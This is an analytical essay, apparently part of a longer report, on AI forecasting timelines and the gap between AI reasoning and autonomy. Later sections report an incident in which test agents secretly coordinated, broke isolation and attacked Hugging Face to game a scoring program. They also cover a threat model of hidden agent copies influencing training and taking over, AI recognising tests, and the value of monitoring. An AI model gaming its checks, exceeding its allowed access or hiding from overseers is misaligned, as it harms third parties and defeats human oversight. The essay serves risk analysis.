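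Besides selection, another problem is that anything that takes a long time accumulates failed predictions, even if it is about to happen. Suppose that in 1957 ten people had predicted when a computer would become chess champion, naming 1960, 1965 and so on up to 2005. By the end of 1990, seven of them would have been wrong, and the other three could not yet have been proved right or wrong.

Some predictions came true later than promised. Simon and Newell promised ten years for chess, and it took almost 40, or about four times as long. Brin promised driverless rides within about five years, and they took eight, or 1.6 times as long. A scenario running at 75% of its planned pace takes 1.3 times as long. These few cases leave out promises that nobody has kept, such as Tesla's drive across America, so the typical delay is probably longer. They also leave out forecasts that were too pessimistic,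 such as the 2024 survey in which researchers expected to wait about 29 years for a famous maths problem and waited less than two.

The correction factors implied by this history range from less than a tenth to four. That spread justifies wide error bars, but gives little reason to add any particular number of years to a forecast. The individual cases are more useful than the count because they show what forecasters overlooked. SRI thought that computer vision was nearly good enough for its robot, and the carmakers underestimated the rare situations that the driver handles during a supervised test drive. Forecasters can look for the same mistakes today, for instance by asking whether a trial of an agent counted the times someone stepped in.

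### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast for full automation of coding both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the date about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In this forecast, coding is fully automated once an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code.

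In August the group gave less weight to time horizons and more to "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028. The forecast doesn't need a separate penalty for unreliable agents, because programmers who spend half the day checking an agent's code have a lower uplift. But it depends on estimates of uplift, which are often employees' guesses about their own speed.

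The group's newest forecast gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November to METR's report on research at Anthropic. They calculated that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

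The step from the first forecast to the second relies on the belief that autonomy follows easily. The first requires AI that is reliable enough at research to replace a company's researchers, and METR's report is relevant to that. The second also requires reliable work in law, sales and management, where checks are slower and much of the knowledge is unwritten. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. Someone who already expected a bottleneck there has no reason to change their mind.

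Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. If it came from AI making each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, he calculates that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. He suspects that Anthropic has also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. The two companies may simply differ, but if he is right, the 2027 forecast relies too heavily on AI's contribution.

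### Patel and Erdil

On 13 November, Patel (2026) similarly shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because of AI's record in mathematics, where it has solved famous problems but has not so far shown much ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can find out by trying it. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other fields might then be enough to find many improvements that people have missed.

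Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He changed his forecast dates because he now expects automated researchers to make the missing inventions soon. He therefore accepts that autonomous AI will follow quickly, but not that little invention remains.

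Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel interviewed him and Kokotajlo together on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo agreed that current AI learns inefficiently from data, but expected this and other weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. Erdil doubts that better software alone can sustain such rapid progress with a roughly fixed supply of computing and real-world data. He puts the chance of such progress over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

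METR's trend can't settle this disagreement, because both men expect agents to keep improving quickly. In 2025 Erdil said he would change his mind about agency if a model finished a new game with no guides. He now expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even so, his median forecast for full automation is 13 years after that.

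## What the gap means for risk

If autonomy trails reasoning for as long as Erdil expects, AI will for years be able to solve very hard problems but still need people to act on the answers. Governments and researchers could use that time to study and regulate powerful reasoners before they have to deal with powerful agents. Anyone who doubts that autonomy will come soon would have a reason to worry less in the meantime.

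### Where autonomy enters the argument

This reassurance relies on the idea that the worst outcomes require an AI that acts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes dangerous systems as having three properties:

- Advanced capability is outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning is making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out in pursuit of objectives.
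- Strategic awareness is having a model good enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

A system with all three and the wrong objectives may seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. It may also work against people who try to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but offers no active resistance. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

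A model that only writes a business plan on request lacks agentic planning, because it doesn't choose its output to advance an objective. If such models come first, people can learn from them, and perhaps use them to supervise the first real agents. Carlsmith expects any systems with all three properties to exist alongside many that lack at least one, and thinks the systems without all three may help manage the risk from those that have them.

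However, agentic planning requires much less than reliable autonomy. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a planner to learn on the job, be extremely reliable, hold long-term goals or plan in every situation. Doubters think agents lack the first two. Even a system that can only answer questions qualifies if it chooses its answers to bring about some outcome. Agents could therefore still do most jobs poorly a decade after someone builds a system with all three of Carlsmith's properties.

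The lag may also close quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. It also cited a doubling time of seven months for time horizons. By November, METR's figure was about half that. At the newer pace, horizons would grow about a hundredfold before a rule that takes two years to write took effect.

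Companies are also trying to close the gap, because an agent that needs constant supervision is worth less to customers. Carlsmith's first reason for expecting developers to build planning agents is that such agents would be useful.

### Accidents and single successes

Unreliable agents can do harm even when nothing is wrong with their goals. A person has a chance to catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in a similar accident.

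Better reliability won't necessarily reduce the number of accidents. Suppose agents do a million jobs a year and cause damage in 1% of them, or 10,000 accidents. If the rate falls to 0.1% and people respond by handing over 50 million jobs, there will be 50,000 accidents. People may also check less carefully. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

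Some harms need only one success in many tries, whereas useful work needs success nearly every time. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time is useless as an employee. But in 20 independent tries it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is about 0.64. With enough copies, much smaller chances add up too:

| Chance of success per try | At least once in 20 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
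|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The task length that matters for this kind of harm may therefore be far longer than the one that matters to an employer. If an agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as on METR's curve for GPT-5, its 5% horizon is about 37 times its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have a 5% horizon of around 1,000 hours, or half a working year. The constant-hazard model gives about 117 hours. Both estimates are well beyond the length of the tasks METR has measured, but even the lower one is more than four times the 50% horizon usually quoted.

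These figures are too alarming for two reasons. First, tries are often not independent. If an agent succeeds on 5% of targets because it can always break into those and never into the others, its chance of breaking into a given target is still 5% after 20 tries. The repeated runs in METR's data tend toward this pattern. Second, failures can expose an attacker. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who then stops further tries, the chance of success within 20 tries at 5% each drops from 64% to under 10%. Monitoring is therefore especially valuable while agents still fail often, provided someone responds to the alarm.

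### Whether agents fail at random or in one direction

How agents fail determines whether another try helps, and it also matters for Carlsmith's argument. An agent that makes a different mistake each time is dangerous in the way faulty machinery is, while one that consistently pursues a wrong goal could become an opponent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

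Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are pure scatter.

On the SWE-bench coding tasks, if a model's code passes a given test in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then p. Over many tests, it is the chance that a test the model failed would pass on a fresh attempt. Retrying can therefore fix incoherent failures, which makes them less worrying in a system with no harmful aim, but more useful to someone who wants a single success.

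The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. Besides doing the coding tasks, they answered multiple-choice questions and questions about AI risk. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run. On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models had reasoned longer or taken more actions.

Longer reasoning could just mean the questions were harder. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were more incoherent.

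Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but equally or slightly less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at pursuing the right goal than at pursuing it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Averaging several answers reduces random variation, but they point out that an agent often can't do this in the real world because it can't take back its first action.

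The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. A superhuman system that almost never erred would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered. Bias is also ambiguous, because a model can fail the same way every time through lack of ability, as when a SWE-bench test is too hard for it.

One of the researchers replied in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and another apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, but both defended the paper itself. The first argued that if a powerful system's remaining errors are scattered, any wrong goals its copies pursue will probably differ, which is better than every copy pursuing the same one.

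RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away systems that hide their goals. The reply was that such a system would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the tests include situations where the system would act on its hidden goal, and a science quiz probably doesn't.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* casts doubt on the comparison of shorter and longer runs. It suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the extra variation in answers from longer runs would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

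The finding about long tasks is still the firmest in the paper, and it fits other evidence that agents become erratic as work goes on. That finding supports the claim about very capable systems much less. The paper also makes an exception for badly specified goals. If training rewards the wrong thing, better models will pursue it more consistently, and bias could come to dominate.

### The break-in of July 2026

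That exception resembles what happened at OpenAI a few months later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra and a colleague from METR, along with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

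The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already found a general way to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days working together on a problem that didn't exist. They were persistent but badly mistaken, rather like the shopkeeping agents that held on to a false belief about a delivery.

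METR found several abilities that doubters had reason to think AI agents still lacked. Many agents ran for days. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer directed hundreds of other agents towards several lines of research. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

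The behaviour could also return in agents with no memory of earlier attempts. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been misusing, which erased an earlier message board. Agents in the new runs had another board working by 8 July. Every new copy of a model starts with the same tendencies, so shutting down one copy may not end a bad plan the way an employee's departure might.

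Sharing also made repeated tries more effective, because once one agent got into Hugging Face's systems, the others could build on its success. What the group could do therefore depended more on its luckiest or most capable members than on the average one.

The agents did not work together smoothly. They got into conflicts, and some broke their own runs while experimenting. During the period METR examined, they never found a general way to fool the scoring program they imagined. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but it can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Most of the leading agents stopped suddenly on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. People therefore regained control with modest losses, unlike in the scenarios that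 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control.

METR's account has its own weaknesses. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found the model unreliable and inclined to describe the agents too charitably, and copies of it made up about 5% of the attackers. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents.

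In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. She now thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. From there, she thinks they could plausibly influence the training of later models and eventually take over. The incident felt to her "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover.

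That percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how long the whole path is. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, so the incident doesn't show how well they could hide. The incident does weaken the reassuring argument, because studying question-answering systems would not have revealed what a thousand agents do when they find one another.

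It also matters that this was hacking, because hacking, like software repair, gives an agent quick feedback about whether each step worked. The agents that ran real businesses and lost money had almost none. The lag between reasoning and acting may therefore be shortest in one of the areas where autonomy is most dangerous, and an agent's failure at running a shop is weak evidence that it would fail at hacking.

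### Autonomy as a threshold

Developers and governments need to decide how much autonomy calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, used capability thresholds to trigger stricter safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the policy database AGORA, lists autonomous research and development and help with weapons of mass destruction among the triggers. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds. If a model had passed one, Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need stronger ones.

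According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards before the next level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the fourth revision since then, and its main parts now include a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats autonomy as one of several preconditions for a loss of control. AI must be able to plan and act alone over long periods, among other capabilities. It must also tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, cites that report when it judges that current AI is not yet capable enough for a loss of control, but it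 adds that evidence of the necessary capabilities is growing.

The evidence behind such judgments is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including agency, deception and the ability to replicate. It rated loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployment, and all the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be too risky to run. The July incident provided some of that realism, but it was an accident and had no control group.

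If tests understate a model's autonomy, its developer may release it without the protection it needs. A few runs can miss a rare success. An evaluator who runs a task six times, as METR does for its time horizons, has only a 26% chance of seeing a success if the agent succeeds 5% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Tests of single agents also miss what groups of agents can do.

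A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise tests. But Uuk and colleagues, whose review covers older models, rated situational awareness, which includes this ability, as "weakly implausible". The soundest study they reviewed found evidence against it, and the two that found evidence for it couldn't rule out that the models were repeating memorised text. Uuk and colleagues note that scoring the studies more generously could raise the rating to "weakly plausible".

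Tests can also overstate autonomy, and METR's may do so for ordinary office work. Developers might then restrict useful agents too early, and regulators might neglect risks supported by firmer evidence. Both mistakes matter, but people can reverse a restriction more easily than a loss of control. A safety threshold should depend on what many copies could achieve at least once, so a time horizon at 80% success, which suits an employer who needs dependable work, is the wrong measure for it.

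Developers can reduce their reliance on any threshold by limiting which systems an agent can reach and what it may do there. Such limits help whether tests overestimate or underestimate autonomy, but only if they work. In July, OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but a piece of shared software connected 1,200 of them.
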